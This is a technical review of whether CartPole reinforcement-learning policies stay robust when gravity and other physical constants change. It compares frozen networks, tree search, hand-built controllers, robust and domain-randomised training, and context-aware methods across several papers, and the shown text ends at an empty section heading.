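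A late correction takes the pole into states that were rare in training. One push changes the angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second, so a policy that alternates left and right seldom swings the pole at 1.5 radians per second. Once the agent balances well, most new entries in DQN's replay memory show a nearly upright pole. Early episodes, when the agent balanced poorly, include some fast swings, but their outcomes reflect gravity of 9.8 m/s².

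In those states the network may rank the two pushes wrongly. Estimates that are equally too high for both pushes do no harm, because the policy only compares them. Pettet and colleagues prove a condition under which the combined method is certain to choose the best action:

$$\alpha\,\epsilon + (1-\alpha)\,\delta \le \frac{\psi}{2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the network's estimates, $\delta$ is the largest error in the search's estimates, and $\psi$ is the true difference in value between the best and second-best actions under the new dynamics. For the frozen network alone, the condition is that its errors are at most half that difference.

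The theory does not tell an experimenter when a change in gravity becomes dangerous. The paper bounds the network's error by $\gamma\eta R/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R$ is the largest reward and $\eta$ measures the change in the transition probabilities. CartPole is deterministic, so even a tiny change in gravity moves a leaning pole to a different next state with certainty, which puts $\eta$ at its maximum of 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 19,800, although no value can exceed 100. (The paper acknowledges that the bound is loose.)

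One corollary is also wrong because it replaces $\psi$ with an upper bound where the argument needs a lower bound. With $\alpha = 1$, the resulting condition always holds, which would guarantee that a frozen network chooses the best action after any change. The score of 22 at 50 m/s² contradicts that guarantee.

The cart can also drift off the track while the pole stays up. Drift could explain the smaller loss at 30 m/s², but not the collapse at 50 m/s², because the average episode there lasted 22 steps and the cart needs more than 30 to reach the edge even if every push is in the same direction. Drift may also have ended episodes in an experiment with a heavier pole. Keplinger and colleagues raised the pole's mass from 0.1 to 1 kg after the first step, and a double deep Q-network trained at the original mass averaged 135.5 steps with a standard error of only 0.3. Such regular failures would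 fit a cart that drifts steadily toward the edge, but the paper reports only the episode lengths.

### Other tests of frozen policies

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also tests a change in gravity alone. It trains PPO policies on poles of varying mass and length, then evaluates them without further learning in a setting labelled "Strong Gravity". The policy from ordinary training fell from 186 to 158 steps out of a possible 1,000. The policy from the paper's best method, a form of robust training, fell from 829 to 473.

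Under strong gravity, the ordinary policy's balancing time fell by 15% and the better policy's by 43%. Both drops support the view that policies depend on the gravity they were trained under, but the percentages are a misleading measure of brittleness. The better policy still balanced the pole three times as long as the ordinary one under strong gravity. The ordinary policy was already dropping the pole early before gravity increased, so its balancing time had little room to fall.

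*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) tests trained DQN policies under different gravities on CartGoal, a task related to CartPole but with a goal state. Ordinary DQN did better across gravities than two methods designed to help policies generalise. This comparison does not show that an ordinary policy for standard CartPole is brittle.

In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format of the Cart-Pole Task*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) reversed the controls, so that the command for left pushed the cart right, and later restored them. They kept gravity at 9.81 m/s² throughout, so the study did not test the effect of changing it. The five learners were a Q-learner with a table of values, a double deep Q-network, a policy-gradient learner, an actor-critic and the reasoning system OpenNARS for Applications. All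 five kept learning after the change in controls.

Every learner's performance dropped sharply when the controls reversed. After each switch, the two Q-learning methods reached the success mark faster than they had in the previous phase, while the policy-gradient learner and the actor-critic needed long retraining. The longer the actor-critic trained with reversed controls, the worse it did when the original controls returned. Only OpenNARS performed about as well at the end as at the start.

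Reversing the controls is a much harsher change than increasing gravity because it makes the old action wrong wherever the choice of action matters. Under higher gravity, pushing the cart toward the side where the pole leans still helps if the pole is at rest. It also matters whether the agent keeps learning. In *Fast TRAC* (2024), a PPO agent that kept learning was little affected by repeated tenfold changes in CartPole's gravity.

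Two other papers run similar experiments, but neither tests a frozen policy under changed gravity. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) halves and doubles CartPole's gravity but trains new agents at each setting, so it measures how well the algorithms learn there. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) tests policies trained only on the standard task, but it changes the actions, push strength and pole length.

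### Whether a better controller could have succeeded

The frozen network's collapse at 50 m/s² is clear evidence of brittleness when judged against the best achievable return. The combined method scored 2,500 there, so the task is possible, and the frozen network lasted only 22 steps because of its policy. The loss at 30 m/s² is also informative, since the task is still easily solvable there.

The score at 500 m/s² is harder to interpret because only about 36% of starts are recoverable, so no controller can average more than about 910 steps in 2,500-step episodes. The combined method's 955 ± 90 is consistent with that ceiling, so it was probably close to optimal. A quick fall from one of the other 64% of starts isn't evidence of brittleness. But the frozen network averaged only 7.1 steps, and saving even 1% of starts would have added about 25, so it must have failed on practically all of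 the recoverable starts too.

The same check applies to the heavier carts in the 2022 experiments, where the frozen network also scored close to zero. With a 10 kg cart, every standard start is recoverable, so the failure was avoidable. Pettet and colleagues suggested that a 25 kg cart might be too hard to control, and the equations partly support this, since about a fifth of starts are unrecoverable at that mass.

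The 2024 results for pole mass are less trustworthy. At 1.5 kg all four methods scored exactly 2.0 with no variation, which Pettet and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of balancing such a pole. But if the total mass is correct, the cart can recover from a resting lean of about 23 degrees, and no pushes can tip the pole past 12 degrees in two steps. Plain tree search also averaged 641 steps with a 1.5 kg pole in tests by Keplinger and colleagues. The likely cause of the 2.0 scores is that only `masspole` was changed, which leaves the total mass outdated. The outdated value makes the denominator of $\ddot\theta$ slightly negative, so a single push throws the pole past the limit and the standard simulator gives a score of exactly 2. Changing gravity cannot cause this error.

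A network trained at 50 m/s² would be a closer comparison for the frozen network than a search that is given the new gravity. Training one would have added little time to the 2024 experiments, where updating the existing Q-network took 430 seconds. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) uses this kind of baseline, training a separate expert for each of its test gravities, from 0.98 to 19.6 m/s².

Each of the two Vanderbilt papers also describes only one trained Q-network, and the training recipes are nearly the same. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) found that DQN's CartPole scores varied widely with the random seed when trained networks were tested in a different physics simulator. The collapse at 50 m/s² proves that a perfect score at 9.8 m/s² does not guarantee success at higher gravity, but another network with the same perfect score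 might have lasted much longer.

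## The case that a good policy hardly notices higher gravity

The double deep Q-network that collapsed at 50 m/s² had lost no performance at 20 m/s², and some researchers would expect the result at 20 to be typical. Gravity doesn't turn an upright pole, and it always pulls a leaning pole further over. The cart has to move under the pole whatever the value of $g$. A policy that has learned to do this should still choose mostly the right pushes when gravity rises.

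The rule that can save every recoverable pole chooses the push by the sign of $\theta + \dot\theta/\lambda$. Gravity enters it only through the growth rate $\lambda$, so the versions for 9.8 and 98 m/s² disagree only when the pole is already swinging back toward the vertical at a moderate speed. For a pole leaning 0.03 radians, that speed is between 0.12 and 0.38 radians per second.

Even then, the choice of push seldom matters when the pole is nearly upright, because the controller can recover after either one. It matters at steeper leans. At 98 m/s², a pole leaning 0.12 radians (6.9 degrees) and swinging back at 0.5 radians per second is recoverable, but a controller following the rule for Earth's gravity pushes the cart the wrong way and the pole falls. Episodes start much closer to upright, so a competent controller should rarely reach such a state.

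### A controller that assumes the wrong gravity

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) tested a controller of this kind in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. The paper formally defines what makes a situation new to an agent, with CartPole as its worked example.

The controller has no neural network. At each step it simulates a push to the left and a push to the right, one step ahead, and chooses the push with the lower score

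$$\left|\,\theta' + 0.005\,\dot\theta'\,\right|,$$

where $\theta'$ and $\dot\theta'$ are the predicted angle and angular velocity. The cart's position and velocity have zero weight. The researchers give the simulation inside the agent one set of physical constants and the real environment another. The agent never corrects its constants, so it is the hand-built equivalent of a frozen policy.

Boult and colleagues report, with some surprise, that the agent performs just as well when gravity or pole length differs from what it assumes. They state the gravity result only in the text and don't say which values they tried. The accompanying heat map shows results for different push strengths instead. The agent fails there only when the push is too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately throws the pole past the limit. They limit their conclusion to "reasonable changes", which could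 mean doubled gravity or something much larger, so it does not directly contradict the finding that a trained network's performance collapses at 50 m/s².

### Wrong predictions, right pushes

The framework explains the result by measuring a change in two ways. Dissimilarity measures how far the new physics departs from what the old physics predicts. The researchers let an agent that is optimal under the old physics act in the new world. At every state it meets there, they compute the next observation under both sets of constants, with the same push:

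$$d = \operatorname{average}_t \left\| x^{\text{old}}_{t+1} - x^{\text{new}}_{t+1} \right\|^2 .$$

Both predictions start from the same state, so a different starting position does not count as a change in the world. The measure is asymmetric because the agent is optimal for one world and the states come from the other.

Regret measures what the agent loses by its choice of push:

$$R = \ell(a) - \ell(a^*).$$

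$\ell$ is 1 if the pole or cart passes its limit and 0 otherwise, $a$ is the agent's push, and $a^*$ is the best push in the new world. The definition needs a horizon of several steps. Pushing left or right leads to the same next angle and cart position, because the simulator updates these with the old velocities. With a one-step horizon, every push would have zero regret, even one that made a later fall unavoidable.

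Suppose a motionless pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and the agent pushes right. If the agent assumes gravity is 9.8 m/s², it predicts that the pole will swing back at 0.277 radians per second. If gravity is actually 98 m/s², the pole swings back at 0.135 radians per second, less than half the prediction. Pushing right is correct at both gravities, so the error does no harm. An error changes the agent's action only if it reverses the ranking of the two pushes.

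Boult and colleagues use the term "managed novelty" for a real change in the world that causes almost no regret. A near-optimal agent can ignore the change if regret is zero, although its predictions will remain wrong. Any regret above zero means the agent could do better by learning the new physics.

### Where the agent reverses its push

The scoring formula shows why this agent is so insensitive to its assumed gravity. In the standard simulator, the next angle is $\theta + \tau\dot\theta$ whichever way the cart goes. The next angular velocity is approximately

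$$\dot\theta' = \dot\theta + \tau\,\frac{g\theta \mp F/M}{D},$$

with the minus sign for a push to the right and $D \approx 0.621$ m as before. Substituting both into the score gives

$$\left|\,\theta\left(1 + 0.005\,\tau\,\frac{g}{D}\right) + (\tau + 0.005)\,\dot\theta \;\mp\; 0.005\,\tau\,\frac{F}{MD}\,\right| .$$

The last term has the same size for both pushes and opposite signs. The agent therefore pushes right when the rest of the expression is positive and left when it is negative. With $\tau = 0.02$, it changes direction where

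$$\theta\left(1 + 0.0001\,\frac{g}{D}\right) + 0.025\,\dot\theta = 0 .$$

The strength of the push has dropped out, so a wrong value for it cannot affect the agent's choice. Gravity appears only in a small correction to the weight on the angle. Making the assumed gravity ten times as large, from 9.8 to 98 m/s², raises that weight by 1.4%, from 1.0016 to 1.0158.

The table lists how fast a pole leaning 0.05 radians to the right must be swinging back before this agent and the rule based on $\lambda$ each stop pushing right.

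| Gravity used by the controller (m/s²) | Rule based on $\lambda$ (rad/s) | Look-ahead agent (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 0.20 | 2.003 |
| 19.6 | 0.28 | 2.006 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 2.016 |
| 98 | 0.63 | 2.032 |

The look-ahead agent keeps pushing until the pole is swinging back much faster than it needs to, so the pole overshoots and the agent has to catch it on the other side. This still works when the true gravity is 98 m/s². In a step-by-step calculation using the small-angle equations from the worst standard start, an agent that assumes 9.8 m/s² chooses the same push at each of the first 18 steps as one that correctly assumes 98 m/s². The pole swings about 1.1 degrees past the vertical, then just under 1 degree back the other way.

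Much of this insensitivity comes from weighting the angular velocity by only 0.005. With a weight of 0.25, raising the assumed gravity from 9.8 to 98 m/s² would have increased the weight on the angle by 66%, so not every look-ahead controller is insensitive to gravity.

The agent also gives no weight to the cart, so after it catches the pole from the worst start at 98 m/s², the cart would drift off the track in about five seconds unless later pushes happened to slow it. A pole-only rule with the Earth value of $\lambda$ corrects the lean so slowly at 98 m/s² that the cart, accelerating to stay under the pole, leaves the track in little more than a second. A rule's weights can therefore matter a great deal at high gravity even when the rule keeps the pole up.

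### Why a sideways force is different

Boult and colleagues also applied a constant horizontal force to the cart, and this did lower performance. Their heat map for this test shows a larger drop the further the actual force is from the one the agent assumes. Once the horizontal force exceeds the controller's 10-newton push, no controller can keep the pole balanced.

CartPole remains symmetrical between left and right when gravity changes. An upright, motionless pole is still the dividing point between states where the agent should push left and states where it should push right, whatever the value of $g$. A sideways force removes this symmetry. If 5 newtons act to the right, the agent's 10-newton pushes become net forces of 15 newtons to the right and 5 to the left, so it must push left three times as often as right to keep the average force on the cart at zero.

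The scoring formula published by Boult and colleagues casts doubt on their explanation that the loss came from the agent's wrong assumption about the force. They reason that the force directly affects which push is correct, but in the formula a mistaken assumption of 5 newtons moves the angle at which the agent changes direction by only 0.0007 radians, or 0.04 degrees. Either their program scored pushes differently from the printed formula, or the real force caused most of the loss and knowing it would have helped this agent very little. The contrast with gravity is still sound as physics.

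### PPO under repeated changes of gravity

An appendix to *Fast TRAC*, a Harvard paper about agents that keep learning while their task changes, provides evidence from a trained network. The paper studies TRAC, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) that limits how far the weights drift from a reference point. The baseline is PPO with Adam, a standard optimiser.

The researchers alternately multiplied and divided CartPole's gravity by ten throughout training, adding random noise at each change. PPO with Adam recovered from most of the changes. The researchers judged gravity shifts too mild to separate the two optimisers, so in the main experiments they used a harsher test, adding a fixed random offset to each of the four observed numbers and periodically drawing new offsets.

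Under the offsets, PPO with Adam collapsed after the first change and did not recover. Its cumulative reward on CartPole was 5.1 × 10⁵, compared with 39.6 × 10⁵ for PPO with TRAC. The Harvard group concluded that PPO with Adam implicitly models the dynamics well but has trouble with unfamiliar observations.

A simpler explanation is that an offset moves the point where the policy should change direction, as a sideways force does. If the angle reading is 0.1 radians too high, a policy that balances the pole at a reading of zero holds it at a lean of 0.1 radians. At 9.8 m/s² the cart must accelerate at about 1 m/s² to stay under the pole, and it leaves the track in a little over two seconds. The offsets in the experiment could be as large as 2, nearly ten times the 12-degree limit in radians. With an offset that large, the angle reading would have the same sign whichever way the pole leaned.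 A policy could therefore cope better with a gravity change than with these offsets without having a good internal model of gravity.

The gravity result is also weak evidence about frozen policies, because the agent never stopped learning. PPO collected 800 steps of experience between updates, so a policy could do badly just after a change in gravity and improve within a few updates. The phrase "policy recovery" in the caption to the gravity results implies that performance sometimes fell first. After one full cycle, the agent had trained at both high and low gravity, so later changes mostly returned it to conditions it had already trained in.

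If the cycle started from the default of 9.8 m/s², gravity in the high phases was near 98 m/s², where the task is still solvable. The experiment shows that ordinary PPO can learn to balance the pole again after large changes in gravity. It doesn't show how a policy trained only at 9.8 m/s² would score at 98 m/s² before any further training.

### Training again at each gravity

*Reliable Policy Iteration* also reports stable performance under changed gravity, with a different experimental design. The researchers compared their own algorithm, RPI, with DQN, double DQN and PPO. They halved gravity in one version of CartPole and doubled it in another, then trained every algorithm from scratch on each version with ten random seeds.

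RPI changes how an agent estimates future return. DQN's estimates are often too high, which can make it replace a good policy with a worse one. RPI uses the highest estimates that don't exceed the next reward plus the estimated return after it, which is meant to keep them from exceeding the true return. In the experiments, its estimates stayed below the true return at every gravity.

The ranking of the algorithms hardly changed. RPI matched PPO and beat both versions of DQN at half and double gravity, as it had at the default. The researchers had tuned each algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate, on the standard task and kept them fixed. Only the learning procedure and its settings therefore carried over from one gravity to another.

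This is useful to anyone who wants to know whether an algorithm needs retuning when the physics changes. It also confirms that agents can learn the task at 19.6 m/s², as the equations of motion predict. But these results would be the same even if a policy trained on the standard task failed completely at 19.6 m/s².

The DQN results also show the need for a comparison at the default gravity. With the largest network and unchanged physics, DQN averaged 75.0 and double DQN 70.8 over the last tenth of training, out of a possible 99.3, while RPI and PPO averaged about 99. These scores are discounted returns with $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting shrinks the differences between policies, so a policy that always drops the pole at step 200 still scores 86.6. A reader who saw only a DQN score of 75 at doubled gravity could easily blame gravity for a weakness that DQN already had at 9.8 m/s².

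### Whether training finds the robust rule

A hand-built rule that works under the wrong physics proves that a robust policy exists, but not that reinforcement learning will find one. The look-ahead agent had an upright pole as its built-in goal, correctly structured equations of motion, and hand-picked weights that made gravity almost irrelevant. A network trained on CartPole starts with none of these and learns only from returns at 9.8 m/s², which do not favour the policies that would also work at 50 m/s².

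The look-ahead rule makes the double deep Q-network's failure at 50 m/s² look more avoidable. In the small-angle equations, the rule also recovers from the worst standard start at that gravity, with the pole swinging about 2.2 degrees past the vertical. The rule is a simple function of two of the four observed numbers and doesn't need to know the new $g$. The network could have represented such a function but had learned a different one.

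*Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction* (2019) reports that small random changes to the masses of the cart and pole had no effect on a learned CartPole controller. The experiment did not change gravity, and it used the 200-step version of the task. Together with the network whose performance did not drop at 20 m/s², this result is reasonable evidence that modest changes in physics are often harmless to a well-trained policy.

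*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) offers the closest comparison of hand-built and learned control in the same changed environments. It used a three-dimensional CartPole with balls moving around the cart, and changed the balls and their behaviour. A controller that looked one or two steps ahead kept the pole up longer than a trained DQN in three of four types of change. When the balls changed, for instance, it balanced the pole for 74% of each episode on average, against 60% for the DQN. In the fourth type, which included balls that attacked the cart, the two did about equally well. But the DQN had reached only 80% in its own training environment, so part of the gap probably arose because it had not mastered the original task. To separate that from brittleness under higher gravity, an experimenter would need to start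 with a network and a hand-built rule that both score perfectly at 9.8 m/s², then raise gravity without retraining the network.

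## Whether training for a range of dynamics helps

Training at a single gravity does not favour policies that also work at others, so researchers have tried training the agent on many versions of the physics, sometimes giving it information about which version it faces. These methods usually help when the test conditions lie inside the training range, but the gains are less reliable outside it. There is little evidence on CartPole's gravity because much of the work varies other constants or uses other tasks.

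### Average case and worst case

Domain randomisation is the simplest change to training. Before each episode, the simulator draws a gravity at random from a chosen distribution $\rho$, and the learning algorithm otherwise runs as usual. If $J(\pi, g)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ at gravity $g$, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \rho}\big[J(\pi, g)\big].$$

Robust training replaces the average with the worst case over a set $G$ of gravities:

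$$\max_\pi \; \min_{g \in G} \; J(\pi, g).$$

The max-min objective is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return. In its general form, the worst case is taken over a set of transition probabilities, so the objective can cover any mixture of changes to the dynamics.

Domain randomisation, which maximises the average score across training episodes, can favour a different policy from the max-min objective, which maximises the worst score across gravities. Suppose policy A scores 500 at 9.8 m/s² and 20 at 50 m/s², while policy B scores 450 at both. If one training episode in twenty uses the higher gravity, A averages 476 and B 450, so domain randomisation favours A. If half the episodes use it, A averages 260, so domain randomisation favours B. The max-min objective favours B however rare the higher gravity is, because B's worst score is 450 and A's is 20.

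Randomising by episode also gives the agent less practice at high gravity than the share of episodes suggests. If half the episodes run at 50 m/s² and policy A drops the pole after 20 steps in each, those episodes make up only about 4% of the steps in DQN's replay memory. An experimenter can correct this by sampling equal numbers of steps from each gravity.

The max-min objective has a different weakness. If the set of gravities includes 500 m/s², where no controller can average more than about 187 steps in CartPole-v1, the worst-case score can't exceed that either. By this measure, a policy that scores 187 there and 200 at Earth's gravity is as good as one that scores 187 and 500. The set should stop at about 171 m/s², where the task is still solvable, or the objective can penalise the shortfall from the best achievable return at each gravity.

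Within the solvable range, the highest gravity is usually the worst case, so robust training is close to training at that gravity alone. This would harm the policy at 9.8 m/s² only if the two gravities required different pushes in states that matter, and near the vertical they mostly don't. In the small-angle equations, pushing according to the sign of $\theta + \dot\theta/\lambda$, with $\lambda$ set to its value for 98 m/s², also works at 9.8 m/s². From the worst standard start, the lean never exceeds 3 degrees and falls below half a degree after six pushes. One policy can therefore keep the pole balanced at both gravities. If robust training lowers the score at 9.8 m/s², it is probably because the policy was harder to learn.

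### Worst-case training on different poles

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* compares average-case and worst-case training. Its ordinary PPO policy, which fell from 186 to 158 steps under strong gravity, was already trained with a form of domain randomisation. The researchers drew the pole's mass between 0.05 and 0.20 kg and its half-length between 0.25 and 0.75 metres, but did not vary gravity.

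The robust methods add an adversary, a procedure that searches for poles on which the current policy does badly. Written in terms of return, their objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P} \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{(m_p,\, l) \sim P}\big[J(\pi, m_p, l)\big] + \kappa\, W^2(P, \hat P) \Big\}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the original distribution of poles and $P$ is the adversary's harder one. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The larger the weight $\kappa$, the closer the adversary stays to the original poles. In each round of training, the program draws 64 poles, the adversary produces a harder version of each, and PPO trains on all 128.

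The methods differ mainly in how the adversary searches. Particle ascent changes each pole separately, in small steps that lower the return, and can get stuck at a pole that is only slightly harder. The paper's multi-start version lets each pole in the batch switch to a harder one found from another starting point. The paper's best method trains a neural network to map each pole to a harder one, and the network's structure prevents the map from moving probability further than necessary.

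| Training method | Soft gravity | Original | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random poles | 217 | 186 | 158 |
| Sinkhorn robust training | 378 | 246 | 183 |
| Adversary network without the special structure | 293 | 228 | 193 |
| Particle ascent | 545 | 342 | 238 |
| Worst pole within a fixed distance | 551 | 345 | 244 |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao robust training | 704 | 435 | 287 |
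| Multi-start particle ascent | 772 | 570 | 340 |
| Structured adversary network | 993 | 829 | 473 |

The scores are mean episode lengths over 1,000 test episodes, with a limit of 1,000 steps and $\kappa = 1$. The paper's description of the experiment doesn't give the value of $g$ for either "Soft" or "Strong" gravity, so readers can't calculate the best achievable return at strong gravity or tell whether 473 is close to it.

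Training on different poles can plausibly help with higher gravity because short poles also fall quickly. With the simulator's standard constants, the shortest and heaviest pole in the training range falls about as fast as the standard pole would at 21 m/s², so the policy had practice with fast falls. It had much less practice with pushes that are weak relative to gravity. In the small-angle equations, the cart can correct the short pole from a lean of up to about 49 degrees, compared with 25 degrees for the standard pole at 21 m/s².

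The table supports worst-case training, but it also reflects how well each method learned the basic task. A good controller can reach 1,000 steps on the original pole, while average-case training reached only 186. The extra 64 poles per round may have helped the robust methods by giving them more experience, but they can't explain most of the gain, because the adversary network without the special structure trained on the same number of poles and reached only 228.

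Changing $\kappa$ is a fairly weak test of caution, because the penalty is small compared with the returns. The researchers scale mass and length by the width of their ranges, so the squared distance between any two poles is at most 2. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 1, the penalty is also at most 2, while returns run up to 1,000. The search uses a smoothed return on a smaller scale, so the penalty may matter somewhat more than this comparison suggests. On the original pole, particle ascent scored 383, 255 and 342 at the three settings, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of caution. The paper's standard errors cover only variation between test episodes. The top two methods kept their order at all three settings in every test condition, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

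Such elaborate adversaries are also unnecessary if gravity is the only constant that varies, because an experimenter can score the current policy at a dozen values of gravity and train it on the one where it does worst.

Robust-training results that leave gravity unchanged, such as those in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, can't replace a test with higher gravity. Raising gravity has the combined effect of weakening the push and shortening the pole, and a policy that tolerates each change separately may still fail when both occur together.

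### Giving the policy the value of gravity

Domain randomisation and max-min training usually train one policy to work without $g$ as an input. The alternative is a policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ that takes gravity as an extra input, so its pushes can vary with gravity.

*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a library that makes such experiments easy to repeat. Earlier papers had tested generalisation on CartPole with different sets of pole lengths, so their results were hard to compare. In familiar tasks, including CartPole, the library turns constants such as gravity, mass and length into named context features with set ranges. An experimenter can show these features to the agent or hide them. The first version had 131 features across all its tasks, and 98% of them affected the dynamics.

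The paper's experiments use tasks other than CartPole. One is Pendulum, in which a motor at the pivot has to swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there. Benjamins and colleagues varied one constant at a time, drawing 100 values from a normal distribution around its default, with a standard deviation of 10%, 25% or 50% of the default. When the context was hidden from the agent, small variations barely affected training, but large variations in a single constant made the task hard to learn. At the 50% setting, showing the agent the context generally improved its performance, most clearly for gravity, length and mass.

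Showing the agent the context may help less in CartPole than in Pendulum. Pendulum's motor is too weak to lift the rod directly at the default gravity, so the agent has to swing the rod back and forth to build up speed, and the best way to do this depends on $g$. In CartPole, the same push is usually right at both high and low gravity. Applying the 50% setting to CartPole would also make the test easy, because about 95% of the gravities would fall between 0.2 and 19.4 m/s², where the task is easily solvable.

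A second experiment included some test conditions outside the training range. The researchers trained DQN agents to land a spacecraft under gravities with a mean of 3.7 m/s², that of Mars, and a standard deviation of 1.45 m/s², then tested them on the Moon, Mars and other planets. On the Moon and Mars, which lay inside the training range, agents that received the value of gravity earned more reward and crashed less often than agents that did not.

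Earth's gravity was more than four standard deviations above the training mean. Some landings there succeeded, whether or not the agents received gravity as an input, but crashes became more frequent as gravity rose. On Pluto, where gravity is very low, the agents failed least often but earned high rewards less often than on Mars or the Moon. Benjamins and colleagues suggest that the agents wasted fuel preparing for a harder landing. Agents that receive $g$ as an input can therefore still make poor decisions at values they never trained on. An easier environment can also lower the score if the agent wastes fuel, but CartPole's reward cannot show a similar effect because it does not penalize unnecessary pushes.

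### Estimating the change from a small sample

A program that isn't given the value of $g$ can estimate its effects from experience. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) reported an early test of this approach on CartPole in *AdaRL*. They trained at gravities of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 m/s² and tested at 15 (interpolation) and 55 (extrapolation).

Their method describes each version of the task by a few numbers called change factors, which are constant within a version and differ between versions. For version $k$, a neural model predicts each component of the next state as

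$$s'_i = f_i\big(\mathbf{m}_i \odot \mathbf{s},\; n_i\, a,\; \mathbf{q}_i \odot \boldsymbol\phi_k,\; \varepsilon_i\big),$$

where $\boldsymbol\phi_k$ contains the change factors, $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The masks $\mathbf{m}_i$, $n_i$ and $\mathbf{q}_i$ consist of zeros and ones, so they determine which inputs affect component $i$.

When only gravity varies in CartPole, one change factor is enough, and the masks should let it affect only the two velocity predictions. The method also discards any factor that cannot influence the reward. For example, when the agent sees images of the cart, the model may need a factor for image noise, but the policy does not.

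A random policy first collects 10,000 trials of 40 steps at each of five gravities. The model then learns from all the data together, and only the change factors differ between gravities. Double DQN learns a policy that takes the state and the change factors as inputs. At a new gravity, the program collects a small sample and adjusts the change factors until the model's predictions fit it. The policy uses the new values without further training.

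Huang and colleagues used 20, 50 or 10,000 samples from the new gravity. Each training gravity had 10,000 trials, so a sample is probably a whole trial. Fifty trials would then be 2,000 steps, or 40 simulated seconds, compared with 400,000 steps at each training gravity. A program given the equations of motion could calculate $g$ from a single step, but this model has to learn the effect of gravity from data.

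The table gives the scores with 50 samples when the agent observes the usual four numbers. The ± values are standard deviations over 30 training runs.

| Method | Gravity 15 | Gravity 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained entirely at the test gravity | 2,486 ± 370 | 694 ± 101 |
| AdaRL | 2,218 ± 982 | 508 ± 138 |
| AdaRL without masks | 1,941 ± 842 | 440 ± 158 |
| PEARL | 1,647 ± 617 | 435 ± 102 |
| CAVIA | 1,603 ± 877 | 392 ± 126 |
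| One fixed policy from the pooled data | 1,099 ± 472 | 205 ± 40 |

PEARL and CAVIA are meta-learning methods, which train on many versions of a task to adjust quickly to a new one. Both received the same samples from the test gravity as AdaRL. The fixed policy is close to plain domain randomisation over the five training gravities.

Estimating the change in gravity helped most where the fixed policy was weakest. AdaRL, which makes this estimate, scored about twice as much as the fixed policy at 15 m/s² and two and a half times as much at 55 m/s². Its lead over PEARL and CAVIA was statistically significant only at 55 m/s², because scores at 15 m/s² varied so much between runs. When the input was single images instead of the four state variables, the fixed policy's score at 55 m/s² fell to 70, while AdaRL reached 353.

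The paper calls the specialist policy, trained entirely at the test gravity, an upper bound, but the equations of motion suggest that much higher scores were possible. At 55 m/s², the worst standard starting state is only about a third of the way to the point where the pole can no longer be recovered. Pettet and colleagues also reached the maximum of 2,500 steps at 50 m/s² by combining tree search with a frozen network. AdaRL came fairly close to the specialist's score of 694, but the specialist had learned the task poorly, so that score is a lower bound on the best achievable return.

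A mathematical guarantee in the paper adds little to these scores. Huang and colleagues bound the error in the estimated values for new versions of the task, and one term of the bound depends on the number $n$ of training versions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The quantity $D$ measures how far the learned distribution of change factors is from the one assumed beforehand, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With five gravities and 95% confidence, this term is at least 0.81 even if $D$ is zero, which rules out almost no possible error values if errors run from 0 to 1.

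### When the training range is too narrow

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* contains the clearest negative result. The July 2025 paper proposes context sample enhancement, which lets an agent practise on nearby versions of the physics while collecting data from only one. The program takes a recorded step and uses calculus to work out how its result would have differed under slightly different constants. For a change $\Delta g$ in gravity, the corrected next state is

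$$\bar s' = s' + \frac{\partial s'}{\partial g}\,\Delta g.$$

The researchers compared this method with local domain randomisation, which runs the simulator at the nearby constants, and with a baseline trained at a single setting. They trained ten DQN policies with each method on CartGoal, where the agent earns more reward for keeping the cart near a target position, and tested each policy on 64 episodes. When gravity changed, the baseline beat both other methods.

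The paper's explanation is that the test gravities were far out of distribution. The original gravity was 10 m/s², and the training changes had a total size of only 0.1, so the policies never trained at a gravity below 9.9 or above 10.1. The changes to gravity were usually even smaller, because the researchers spread the 0.1 across five quantities: gravity, two masses, pole length and the target position. A typical change to gravity was about 0.045 m/s², or less than half a per cent, while a change of the same size to the pole's mass was about 45%.

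At a lean of 0.05 radians, raising gravity by 0.1 m/s² changes the pole's next angular velocity by only 0.00016 radians per second, while a single push changes it by about 0.29. The altered steps therefore gave the policy almost no experience of stronger gravity.

The paper proves that, in general, the error in estimated returns grows with the square of the distance from the training conditions. In CartPole's one-step update, however, the next state depends linearly on gravity, so the correction is exact for a change of any size and the approximation is not the problem. The researchers could have generated accurate steps for 20 or 50 m/s² from data collected at 10 m/s². Those steps would still have started from states that were common at 10 m/s², few of which have the pole leaning steeply, but they would have tested the method much better.

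A narrow range explains why the two methods gained nothing, but not why they did worse than the baseline. They may have done worse because all the networks received the physical constants as inputs, and a network that has learned to respond to differences of 1% in gravity may respond badly when that input doubles. This can't fully explain the results, because context sample enhancement slightly outperformed the other methods when the pole's mass rose above 1.75 kg, more than 17 times its training value.

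Both methods beat the baseline on PendulumGoal, a similar variant of Pendulum, as gravity varied. The training gravity was only 2 m/s², so a change of 0.1 was 5% of it. Future experiments on CartPole should set the size of the change separately for each constant.

### The cost at normal gravity

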